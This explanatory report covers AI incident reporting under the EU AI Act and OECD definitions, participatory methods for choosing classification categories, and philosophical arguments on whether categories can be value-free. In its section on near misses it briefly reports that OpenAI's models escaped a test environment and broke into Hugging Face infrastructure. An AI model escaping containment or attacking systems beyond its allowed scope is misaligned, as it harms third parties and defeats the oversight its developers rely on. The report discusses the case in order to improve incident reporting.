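Moderation reports cover decisions that a company meant to make. Incident reports cover things that went wrong, so the form's designers first have to define harm. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

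- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The words "serious" and "irreversible" exclude many incidents. Read literally, they might exclude a two-day failure of a city's water supply if engineers fully repaired it and nobody was seriously harmed.

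The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 narrows the third outcome further. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), companies would have to report breaches of fundamental rights only if they were significant and large-scale. A single death is reportable, but a system's refusal to give one person a loan because of her ethnicity probably is not. The threshold spares regulators many individual disputes, but it also makes discrimination harder to notice early, when few people have complained.

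The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines incidents more broadly in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An incident can be a series of events, disruption of infrastructure need not be irreversible, and harm to communities counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2020, is broader still and accepts alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment.

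### Which EU reporting duties apply now

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to a national authority. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some provisions, but not Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026 (revised text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Because those rules determine whom Article 73 covers, a provider could argue that it has nothing to report yet. The Commission had not published its final guidance by late July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

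Since August 2025, companies with the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

Even when Article 73 of the AI Act takes full effect, its reports will not give a complete count of harm. For medical devices, companies will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the article, because other laws already require them to report deaths and injuries. This avoids duplicate reports, but anyone who wants to count all deaths linked to AI will have to combine several sets of records.

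The deadlines also involve judgments about urgency. A provider has at most two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. Lawmakers may have reasoned that a disruption can spread and that the cause of a death takes longer to establish.

### Near misses and slow harm

The AI Act counts an event as a serious incident only if harm has occurred, which leaves out near misses. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", so countries that adopt its terms can record near misses under that term.

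A form that leaves out near misses could omit events that regulators could learn from. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the public and the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If OpenAI had stopped the models just before they reached Hugging Face, regulators would have had almost as much to learn about the weakness of the test environment, but the event might not have met the definition of a reportable incident because it would have harmed nobody.

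Slow harm is also hard to report, because there may be no single event to describe. Suppose a hiring tool cuts older applicants' chance of an interview from 20% to 18%. Across 50,000 older applicants, that is 1,000 lost interviews, but no applicant can tell whether they lost one because of the tool. A loss of that size might meet the draft guidance's test of scale, but discovering it would require records for all the applicants, which usually only the employer or the tool's provider has.

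An article in Tech Policy Press criticises the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one incident. It warns that the most serious risks may come from several systems interacting, with effects that build up over many occurrences.

The AI Act has a category for collective harm called "widespread infringement", which covers unlawful acts that have harmed, or are likely to harm, the shared interests of people in several EU countries. It would not cover a practice that affected 100,000 people in a single country, or a harmful practice that broke no law.

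### Who reports and whom they name

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the system's provider normally reports the incident, although in some cases the organisation using the system does. The provider knows most about how the system works but also has the most to lose from a report. To reduce this conflict, the Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. People harmed by a system cannot file these reports. They can complain to a national authority, but only if they think someone has broken the Act.

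Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from citizens, all using the same standard fields. Someone who lost a job interview could then file a report that regulators could compare with the employer's. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, adds the choice of whether to allow anonymous reports. Anonymity can protect employees who report their own company, but it makes follow-up questions harder to ask.

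Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors then review it. The database has separate fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (the organisation using the system) and the people harmed. The word "alleged" is useful because many entries come from news stories that no authority has investigated. The database can include incidents that companies would prefer not to report, but it depends heavily on what journalists notice.

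Separate fields for the developer and deployer also let whoever files the report name both without deciding which is at fault. In the hiring example, the developer may have trained the tool badly, or the employer may have used it for jobs it was not designed for. If the form had a single field for the responsible company, the person filing the report would have to choose between them before anyone had investigated.

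Sometimes the victim cannot fill in the field for the developer's name. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and that OpenAI revealed five days later that the attack had used its models. A form that required the developer's name could have delayed Hugging Face's report, but a form without that field would have made it harder to link the two companies' accounts.

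Reports from providers may also leave basic questions unanswered. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred and where the EU was affected. The request suggests that the Commission could not get a reliable total from the reports it already had, though it does not prove that either company broke a reporting rule.

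### Fixed fields and free text

Scale is the best argument for fixed fields. The moderation database receives about 245 statements a second, far more than any regulator could read. Software can count fixed answers immediately, and shared fields let researchers compare platforms that use different languages. The Commission's software also checks each statement and rejects it if an answer isn't permitted, such as "maybe" for whether a decision was automated. It can't detect when a permitted answer is misleading.

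The main benefit of a common form for reporting AI incidents is comparison across countries. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria for describing an incident and cut them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* presents the result as a shared approach that leaves countries free to decide how to respond. A shorter form is quicker to complete, so companies may be more willing to use it. But the OECD selected criteria partly by how often they appeared, and a detail can be rare in past records just because nobody had to supply it.

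Fixed fields leave out whatever their designers did not foresee, and often the reasons for a decision. Free text can record both, and it can also explain what an answer such as "other" means. When a platform had given only "other" as the type of content, *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, used the text field in which the platform had to specify what it meant.

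Free text is harder to compare, and a platform can satisfy the requirement to describe the facts by pasting the same sentence into many statements. Language models can now sort large amounts of text, so the lack of time to read it is a weaker objection than it was, but they cannot recover facts that the platform never wrote down. Free text may also expose personal information, which the European Commission tells platforms to leave out. Some people who use the data never see the longer explanations, because the Commission omits them from the smaller "light" files it offers for download.

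Most of these forms combine fixed fields with free text, so their designers mainly have to decide which answers to make mandatory. The AI Act lets a provider send an incomplete report quickly and a full one later. A provider could use fixed fields on the first day to record who was hurt and which system was involved, then explain the cause in its own words after an investigation. Each year, the Commission could read a random sample of the explanations filed under "Other violation" in the moderation database. If many described the same kind of rule, it could add a category for it, though this would work only if the platforms' explanations were specific.

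## Methods for choosing and contesting categories with affected people

If the Commission added a category after reading platforms' explanations, the users who had lost their posts would still have no part in choosing it. Researchers, librarians and AI companies have tried several ways of giving affected people a say. Some methods only let people influence how a system labels individual items, while others let them rewrite the category definitions or draw up the whole list of categories.

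### Choosing whose judgments count

Many classifiers learn from a majority vote among annotators, which discards the views of outvoted annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps the label set but lets the person running the classifier choose whose views should count. It does this with a model that predicts how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. The dataset contains 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

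The person running the classifier fills twelve seats on an imaginary jury, for example by asking for six women and six men. The software picks matching annotators at random, predicts how each would rate a comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median jury's result. In one sample output, eight jurors call a comment toxic and four do not, and 85% of the juries with that make-up call it toxic.

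Suppose a drag queen greets a friend online with a slur that both use affectionately. In this invented example, the software predicts that LGBTQ jurors would rate the comment 0.4 on average and other jurors would rate it 1.4, and the site deletes any comment with an average above 1.

| LGBTQ jurors | Other jurors | Average rating | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.23 | Toxic |
| 4 | 8 | 1.07 | Toxic |
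| 5 | 7 | 0.98 | Not toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 0.90 | Not toxic |

If a site started with four LGBTQ jurors, replacing one of the other jurors with a fifth would keep the greeting from being deleted. The software can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. This shows the site's owner how much a decision depends on who is judging, but an owner who has already decided what to delete could also use it to find a jury that agrees.

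Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high as among the original annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions, which is good evidence that the choice of jurors matters. This does not show that the new decisions were better, since people who disagree about a comment have no shared standard for deciding who is right.

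The predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The method's main weakness is that the jurors take no part. Software predicts what they would say, and someone else decides which of them to include. None of them can object that "toxic" is the wrong word for an affectionate slur. Gordon and colleagues imagine a site owner who invites members to agree on a jury, which would give the members a say in who judges but not in the labels.

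### Discussing labels and rewriting definitions

Wikipedia's volunteer editors use AI tools to find edits that damage articles. The labels for training and testing one of these tools, ORES, came from a separate website where each edit was labelled by only one editor. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets editors label edits during their normal work and discuss the results. Each editor records a personal label and can mark it as uncertain. The group also settles on a shared label, which anyone can change. The tool does not set the shared label by majority vote, because Wikipedia's editors prefer to decide by discussion.

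Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. For each edit, they judged whether it damaged the article and whether the person who made it was acting in good faith. An early dispute concerned an edit that added links to a passage that was already mostly links. One editor thought this damaged the article because it made the passage harder to read. Another agreed that there were too many links but did not consider that damage.

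The editors could not settle the dispute with the original definition, which described the label only as showing whether an edit caused damage. In a new definition, they told labellers to compare the article before and after the edit, ignore other possible improvements, and choose "not damaging" if the edit made no difference. They also decided to leave out edits that administrators had hidden, so that the public could inspect all the data.

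The editors could therefore change much more than a simulated juror can, but they kept the two questions that the researchers had taken from the older system.

To test the labels, the researchers recruited five other editors and gave them 33 edits on which Wikibench and the older system differed. Without seeing either set of labels, these editors agreed with Wikibench's more often, though the sample was small. The labels also affected which AI tool looked better. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had developed a replacement for ORES that predicts whether editors will undo an edit. According to its documentation, the replacement outperformed ORES at this in almost all scenarios. Kuo and colleagues used the shared labels to test how well each tool ranked damaging edits above harmless ones. ORES scored 0.84 and the replacement 0.79, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

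People undo edits for many reasons. In one case a vandal kept undoing an editor's repairs, and the replacement flagged a repair as damaging. The hospital software had a similar flaw because it predicted cost when the hospital wanted to know about health.

Wikibench takes up participants' time. The researchers asked each participant for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days, and offered $150 in total. One participant worried that newer editors would follow the "big guys" because everyone could see who had chosen which label. The participants were people who check others' edits. Newcomers whose edits the tools flag might define damage differently, but the study did not recruit them as a group.

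### Public rules for language models

With language models, participants usually help to write rules in ordinary sentences. In *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a project led by Google DeepMind, researchers held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Bergman and colleagues argue that most earlier research had asked how to give AI systems values and paid less attention to whose values these should be. Participants discussed text written by language models, and the researchers conclude that reacting to concrete examples brings out views people hold but have not put into words. Rules from such discussions can reflect concerns that a developer would miss, but researchers still have to turn a conversation into a rule, and a few groups cannot speak for everyone who shares their background.

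Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran a larger exercise with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The company trains models to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution, which its staff had drawn up. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) built another constitution from the suggestions and votes of 1,002 American adults. The sample reflected the population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not be balanced by race because the survey company's tools did not track it.

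Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the probability of agreement in one group by the probability in the other:

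consensus score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

They kept statements that scored at least 0.723. Suppose 70% of participants are in group A and 30% in group B. A statement supported by 98% of group A and 70% of group B has about 90% support overall, but it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement supported by 86% of each group has less support overall, but it scores 0.74 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus score makes it harder for a large group to outvote a small one, but only if the software puts the minority in its own group. If 5% of each group object to a statement, the statement still scores 0.90 and passes easily, even if those 5% are the people it would affect most.

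Anthropic found that the two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained a model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine social categories they tested and did equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively when it might otherwise have refused to answer.

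The organisers still made many of the decisions:

- They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because earlier trials had produced poor data.
- They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles.
- They removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. One said that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.
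- They set the cutoff so that the public constitution contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

Huang and colleagues had reasons for each choice. For example, a constitution of similar length was more likely to work with their existing training method. They also published the choices and the anonymised votes, so critics can check what a different cutoff would have included.

The effect of the votes is harder to check because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied whether models trained on a constitution follow particular principles. A principle could therefore win a vote without changing the model's answers.

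Later projects have changed what participants supply. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a method that also uses people's reasons for preferring one answer to another. It turns those reasons into principles for particular situations and keeps the ones that best predict people's preferences. It also draws general principles from people's statements of their values, favouring the statements closest to the centre of the whole collection as a rough stand-in for consensus. An unusual statement would score poorly even if it came from the people who knew most about the problem.

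The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a framework that lets any group write a constitution for an open-source model. A patients' association, for example, could set its own rules without waiting for a company to consult it, but would still have to persuade other people to use the resulting model.

### Vocabularies that communities run

Communities have the most control when they maintain the list themselves. The Homosaurus is a vocabulary of LGBTQ terms for libraries and archives. *Building and sustaining the Homosaurus, an inclusive LGBTQ+ linked data vocabulary* (St-Amour, Adolpho and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1982, when staff at a gay and lesbian documentation centre in Amsterdam began a list of Dutch keywords. The early versions reflected the centre's collection and covered white gay men in the most depth. Two editors added hundreds of terms between 2013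 and 2015, and more than 40 people in nine countries now run the project.

Anyone can suggest a term. The committee for English terms considers whether LGBTQ communities use or have used it, whether it is relevant to them, and whether mainstream vocabularies already cover it well. A member then drafts a definition, links the term to broader and narrower ones, and notes any matching Library of Congress heading. The whole committee must approve the entry, and committees for other languages review it before the next release. There are two releases a year.

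This process gives the members control over which terms are listed and over their names, definitions and hierarchy. No outside cataloguer can place homosexuality under a heading for sexual disorders, as the Library of Congress once did. St-Amour and colleagues report that more than 150 institutions use the vocabulary. In *Mediating Queer and Trans Pasts* (2022), two people who helped develop it describe the work as "queer information activism", so they do not present their choices as neutral.

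The Homosaurus depends on volunteers and uncertain funding. In April 2025, the Trump administration cancelled a three-year federal grant for a Spanish version, but the team still finished it. Terms in other languages were long based on the English ones, which left little room for ideas that English speakers have no word for. The project now gives each concept a language-neutral code, so a term can exist in Spanish without an English equivalent.

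A separate vocabulary can also give the maintainers of the mainstream one an excuse not to change it. The Library of Congress, for example, rejected a heading that cataloguers had proposed and suggested the Homosaurus instead. That does not help readers whose library uses only Library of Congress headings.

New Zealand's Māori Subject Headings, or Ngā Upoko Tukutuku, began with similar complaints from Māori readers, who found the American and European terms in library catalogues confusing, unhelpful or wrong. Scoop's *NZ Libraries Collaborate To Enhance Access To Information For Maori* reports that a government minister said at the 2006 launch that, until two weeks earlier, people looking for material on the haka had to search for "Maori postural dance".

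According to Te Rōpū Whakahau (2015), the association of Māori library and information workers, the project began in 1998, when New Zealand's main library association set up a working party. In 2004 a Māori researcher held group interviews with students, staff and library users in six towns and cities, and the project also surveyed librarians, academics and students. A team of librarians and advisers on Māori language and custom drafted the first headings in 2005. The list had more than 1,000 headings when it launched.

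The headings follow a Māori view of the world in which people, spirit and mind are connected, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Ngā Upoko Tukutuku*. A Māori-language working group creates new terms and resolves problems with existing ones, according to the library's *Te Whakakaokao*. When someone asked for a heading for electromagnetic waves, the group realised it had none for any kind of wave and added one for ocean waves too. It generally avoids words borrowed from English, but made an exception for "loyalty oaths" because it regarded them as a European idea.

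Te Rōpū Whakahau wants libraries to use the headings more widely. The National Library adds them only to works in Māori or about Māori. The association points out that children who have grown up speaking Māori will want to look up every other subject too. A lack of training is also an obstacle. In a survey of 208 people for LIANZA's *New Zealand-based cataloguing paper* (2025), respondents who had taken courses overseas said the most obvious gap was training in the Māori headings. The only local course they mentioned had closed in 2023.

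Bryant's *Whāia te mātauranga* (2015) found that librarians valued the headings but that hardly anyone had published an evaluation of how libraries used them. The case that readers recognise their own terms is strong, but few studies have measured how much more they find in the catalogue.

### What an appeal can change

Most people first learn of a category when someone applies it to them, and their usual remedy is an appeal. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to challenge a platform's decision free of charge, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the appeal. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to court or, under Article 21, to an independent dispute body whose decisions do not bind the platform.

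These appeals mostly test whether the platform applied its category correctly. A platform has to restore a post if the complaint gives it enough reason to conclude that the post was neither illegal nor against its terms. The user who wrote that someone should slap a councillor until she resigned could win by showing that the comment quoted a play. The user would find it much harder to win by arguing that the platform's rule on violence should exempt jokes about politicians, if the rule plainly covers them.

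The same problem affects people who want a post removed. Under Facebook's rules in early 2017, someone who appealed the company's decision to leave up an insult to black children would have lost, because the reviewer had followed the rule. The company would have counted the decision as upheld in its statistics. A badly chosen category can therefore produce good appeal figures if reviewers apply it consistently.

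Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms, so a user could challenge the rule itself by arguing that it restricts speech too much. A successful challenge would probably restore only one post without changing the rule. Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board have a similar limit, because the board's policy advice is not binding.

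People who object to the category itself usually need a campaign, such as the Dartmouth students' petition against the heading "Illegal aliens". That campaign took years, whereas an appeal can correct a single mistake quickly and without allies. A platform could connect appeals to campaigns by letting users mark a complaint as "the rule is wrong" and publishing how many did so for each category.

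### Annotators who notice bad categories

Annotators apply a new label set to thousands of examples before the public sees the system, so they are often the first to find that a category does not fit. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied such workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at a company in Argentina. They collected 210 sets of instructions and conducted 55 interviews, 41 with workers and the rest with managers and clients.

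One task asked workers to sort faces into "White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian, Ambiguous". Many of the Latin American workers thought these American categories made no sense. In a gender task, the choices were "Male", "Female" and "Other", but "Other" meant the picture contained no face. A worker on a hate-speech task said the client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino reader might well.

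Some omissions could affect safety. One client's instructions for labeling street scenes covered pedestrians sitting on the ground or on a bench, but the client later had to add people lying down. Miceli and Posada argue that the client had failed to consider that some people sleep in the street, which people who label many street pictures would easily notice.

Workers on the three platforms could not change the labels or suggest changes, and complaining was risky. One worker who lost his account without explanation said he did not ask why, because "if you ask anything, you get banned". Most of the Venezuelans depended on the work. They earned about $20 a week on average, when the country's minimum wage was, according to workers, around $1 a month.

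The platforms' quality checks also discouraged objections. They compared a worker's answers with existing labels, the worker's own earlier answers and probably other workers' answers, so a worker who rejected a category on principle would look the same as a careless one. Workers wrote guides to help one another give the expected answers and avoid bans. High agreement in the finished data may therefore show that workers had learned what the client wanted, even if many thought the categories were wrong.

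At the Argentine company, workers could raise concerns with managers, but the concerns rarely reached the client. Miceli and Posada saw only one project there in which workers helped create the labels. The client wanted names for vehicles in "neutral" Spanish, and the workers spent much of their time discussing which words the client would consider neutral.

Clients have good reason to want uniform answers, because a self-driving system will learn from inconsistent examples if one worker labels a police car "police car" and another labels it "car". But workers can follow a definition and still report that it is faulty. Meta's annotators for *SAM 3* could reject an unsuitable phrase, and one of the Venezuelan platforms let workers comment on the output of algorithms. An "objection to this label" button would let workers report faulty labels at little expense, provided that they did not lose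 pay or their accounts for using it.

Miceli and Posada recruited their Venezuelan interviewees through workers' online groups, so the study cannot show how common these experiences are. It is much stronger evidence of how low pay, fixed menus and automatic scoring can together keep a client from learning about a known fault.

### Time, expertise and disagreement

A fair criticism of participation is that most people have neither the time nor the training to design categories. Huang and colleagues had to provide example statements because participants in their trials were confused without them. Organisers can reduce the burden by paying participants and fitting the work into what they already do, as Wikibench did for editors who were checking edits anyway.

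Participants also have knowledge that developers lack. One Wikibench editor could not see why adding a picture of a coffee product had been labelled as damaging, but an editor from Singapore had left a note explaining that the picture showed a company logo and broke copyright. Technical experts can still do the parts that need training. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public chooses broad objectives for how a model should behave, and experts write the detailed rules to achieve them. However, the experts decide more when the public's objectives are vaguer.

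Members of a community also disagree with each other. A single "community view" can leave out a minority's view just as a developer's list can, and the people with the most time or seniority may dominate. Wikibench stores every editor's personal label beside the shared one, so later users can see when a decision was close. The Māori headings use one preferred term but also record the terms that particular iwi (tribes) use, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *How Ngā Upoko Tukutuku works*. These records let people reopen the disagreement later. Developers' own lists rarely include this information.

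### Separate lists and shared figures

A library that uses its own vocabulary may find it harder to exchange records with other libraries, and two chatbots with different constitutions are harder to compare. Libraries usually address this by keeping a shared vocabulary alongside their own. The National Library of New Zealand adds Māori headings alongside Library of Congress headings, so readers can search by either. The Homosaurus lists exact and close matches to Library of Congress headings, which software can use to translate between the two vocabularies.

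Matching the two lists works best when they divide a subject in the same way. As with the keywords that the Commission merged, software can combine a community archive's narrow headings into a broad national one but cannot split the broad heading back into the narrow ones. Archives that want both local detail and comparable totals therefore do better to record the narrower categories first. Someone also has to update the matches whenever either list changes, which is a real burden for a project run by volunteers.

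### Consultation after the decision

A company can also settle everything important first and then consult people to make the decision look fair. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made a similar complaint about city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She classed consultation as tokenism if officials remained free to ignore the result.

*Collective Constitutional AI* is partly open to this criticism. Participants could influence the principles but not whether Anthropic should build the model, and the company had not promised to use their constitution in its products. It adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3, released in 2024. The researchers could reply that they had presented the project as an experiment and listed their own decisions openly. Outsiders can compare what the public asked for with what the company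 used, which they cannot do when a company consults people in private.

Consultation is more convincing when participants can set conditions or say no. In a statement accompanying their labels, the Wikibench editors warned that the 757 edits were not a representative sample and said that nobody should use the data elsewhere on Wikipedia without first establishing a strong consensus among editors.

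## Whether categories can be free of values

Affected people can replace one set of categories with another, but some philosophers hold that no replacement could be free of values. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can divide the same subject into categories in many ways.
2. Evidence about the subject does not single out one division as correct.
3. The division someone chooses affects who bears the errors and who gets the benefits.
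4. Choosing a division therefore takes a value judgment.

The website with 100 comments fits all three premises, since two perfect classifiers labeled the same comments and burdened different people. But the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a developer could pick a label set by tossing a coin, which would affect people without the developer having judged anything.

The philosopher Zina Ward distinguishes several meanings of "value-laden", and *Values in Machine Learning*, a December 2025 preprint by Sterkenburg, adopts her distinctions. Values can cause a choice, or a choice can affect things people value. Both are true of almost everything scientists do, so neither is very informative. Values can also be someone's actual reason for a choice, or a reason that would justify it. In Ward's example, a politician who owns nursing homes votes for better care for the elderly because he wants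 the profit, but he could justify the vote by pointing to inequality in health care. The argument about categories works best as a claim about justification. The developer who tossed a coin would need more than evidence to defend the result to someone it disadvantaged.

### Underdetermination and inductive risk

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a conclusion when it fits other conclusions equally well. The numbers 2, 4 and 8 fit a rule of doubling, which makes the next number 16. They also fit a rule of adding 2, then 4, then 6, which makes it 14. Anyone who prefers the first rule needs a further assumption, for instance that simpler rules are more likely to be true.

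The problem is harder to escape with categories. The two number rules contradict each other, so the next number could show that one of them is wrong. But "rude language" and "threat" can both be true of the same comment, so the website's owner could read a million more comments without finding one that proved either label set false.

A second argument starts from the possibility of error. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that scientists never completely verify a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Scientists should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

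Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive risk and values in science* that the same reasoning applies within a study, before anyone announces a result. Suppose a pathologist must label each of 100 tissue slides from a test of an industrial chemical as "tumour" or "no tumour". Fifteen show clear tumours and ten are borderline, so the total could be anywhere from 15 to 25. A high count could lead to needless regulation, and a low one could leave people exposed to a poison. A third label, "borderline", would pass the decision on to whoever reads the results.

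The best-known reply to Rudner's argument is that scientists should report only probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument had faults but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they must communicate their results.

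Even if the reply worked, it would not show that categories are free of values, because developers who report only the probability that a comment is toxic have still decided to measure toxicity. The argument that the list of categories itself involves values depends more on underdetermination than on inductive risk.

### Words that describe and judge

Some labels contain a judgment in their ordinary meaning. "Abuse" describes how someone behaved and also condemns it, as "cruel" does. Philosophers call these thick concepts, in contrast to thin ones like "wrong", which condemn an act but barely describe it. The thirteen anomaly categories in the surveillance dataset UCF-Crime include "abuse" as well as the purely descriptive "explosion".

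A developer might try to replace "abuse" with a plain description such as "hits another person repeatedly". That would include a boxing match and leave out a carer who withholds food. The developer could add an exception for sport and a clause about neglect, but would choose both by asking which behaviour is wrong. Some philosophers think every thick concept can in principle be split into a description and an attitude. Others, including Bernard Williams, who made the term "thick concept" well known in the 1980s, doubt that anyone could tell which acts a word like "abuse" covers without understanding the point of condemning them.

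A developer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because even if the split is possible, someone still has to choose the description, and will probably choose it because it matches what people condemn. Plain wording still helps, since annotators can apply it more consistently and critics can see exactly what it includes.

### Johnson's case

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that algorithms themselves are not neutral. People often assume they are, even while accepting that biased data or careless use can bring values into an AI system. Johnson sets aside prejudiced engineers and commercial pressure, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer could build a value-free algorithm for real use.

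Her argument begins with underdetermination. A learning algorithm has to generalize beyond its training examples, so its designers must make assumptions that the data do not supply. Defenders of value-free science answer that such assumptions can be purely epistemic, serving only the search for truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn's standard list of epistemic virtues is accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

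Johnson gives two reasons for doubting that anyone can keep such a list separate from social values. The first, from the philosopher Helen Longino, is that somebody has to justify using this list and not another. If accepted theories have ignored women, preferring consistency with them helps to keep women out of view, even though consistency sounds neutral. A scientist who prefers novelty to avoid this is relying on a social value, and on this view so is one who is content with consistency.

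The second reason is that a virtue can take on the values of the society where people apply it. American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that did not account for average differences in their metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been receiving nearly twice as much as they should, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treats men as the standard case. The example shows how much harm an overly broad category can do. It is weaker evidence that epistemic and social values are inseparable, because the single dose was inaccurate for women, so a scientist who cared only about accuracy would also have had reason to reject it.

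Johnson then identifies choices inside machine learning. Engineers pick a type of model and a loss function, the formula that determines how heavily each kind of error counts during training. They also decide how much error to tolerate. A program that recognises human shapes could be acceptable at 75% accuracy for switching on office lights, but it should be nearly perfect in a self-driving car.

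Her main example is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate it did white defendants. Researchers then showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. The invented figures below show why.

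| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled "high risk" | 80 | 20 |
| Share of "high risk" people who reoffend | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of "low risk" people who reoffend | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled "high risk" | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The labels are fair in one sense, because "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than six times as likely to get that label as those in group B. The designers could reduce this gap by letting the labels mean different things in the two groups. They could not determine from more data which kind of fairness matters more in a courtroom.

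Johnson allows that a small value-free part might remain if a program only updated probabilities from fixed evidence. She doubts even this, and says a program restricted to that role would have very little use.

### Sterkenburg's reply

Sterkenburg agrees that machine learning involves value judgments but thinks that some of the reasoning is too quick. An assumption that fills the gap between data and conclusion need not be a value. Suppose a chemist finds that one sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape and infers that other samples will too. The chemist assumes that each crystalline substance has its own characteristic shape. This assumption goes beyond the evidence from one sample, but it is a factual belief about salts that could turn out to be false.

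His example from machine learning is a system that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. To make it accurate, they designed its network around what they knew about shapes, for example that a feature detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in other parts.

Sterkenburg also objects to the inference that if evidence cannot justify this assumption, values must. David Hume argued that nothing ultimately justifies the expectation that the future will resemble the past. If Hume was right, moral and political values can't justify it either, so the fact that evidence can't justify an assumption does not by itself give values a role.

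Sterkenburg accepts the conclusion for a more practical reason. When engineers turn a theory into a working system, they inevitably make some choices on grounds other than truth. LeCun's team could not train its network with the most obvious measure of error, a count of mistakes, because the training method needed a smoother formula. The team chose one of several that would have worked. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with ethical and social values. He also leaves inductive risk aside, though he notes philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument.

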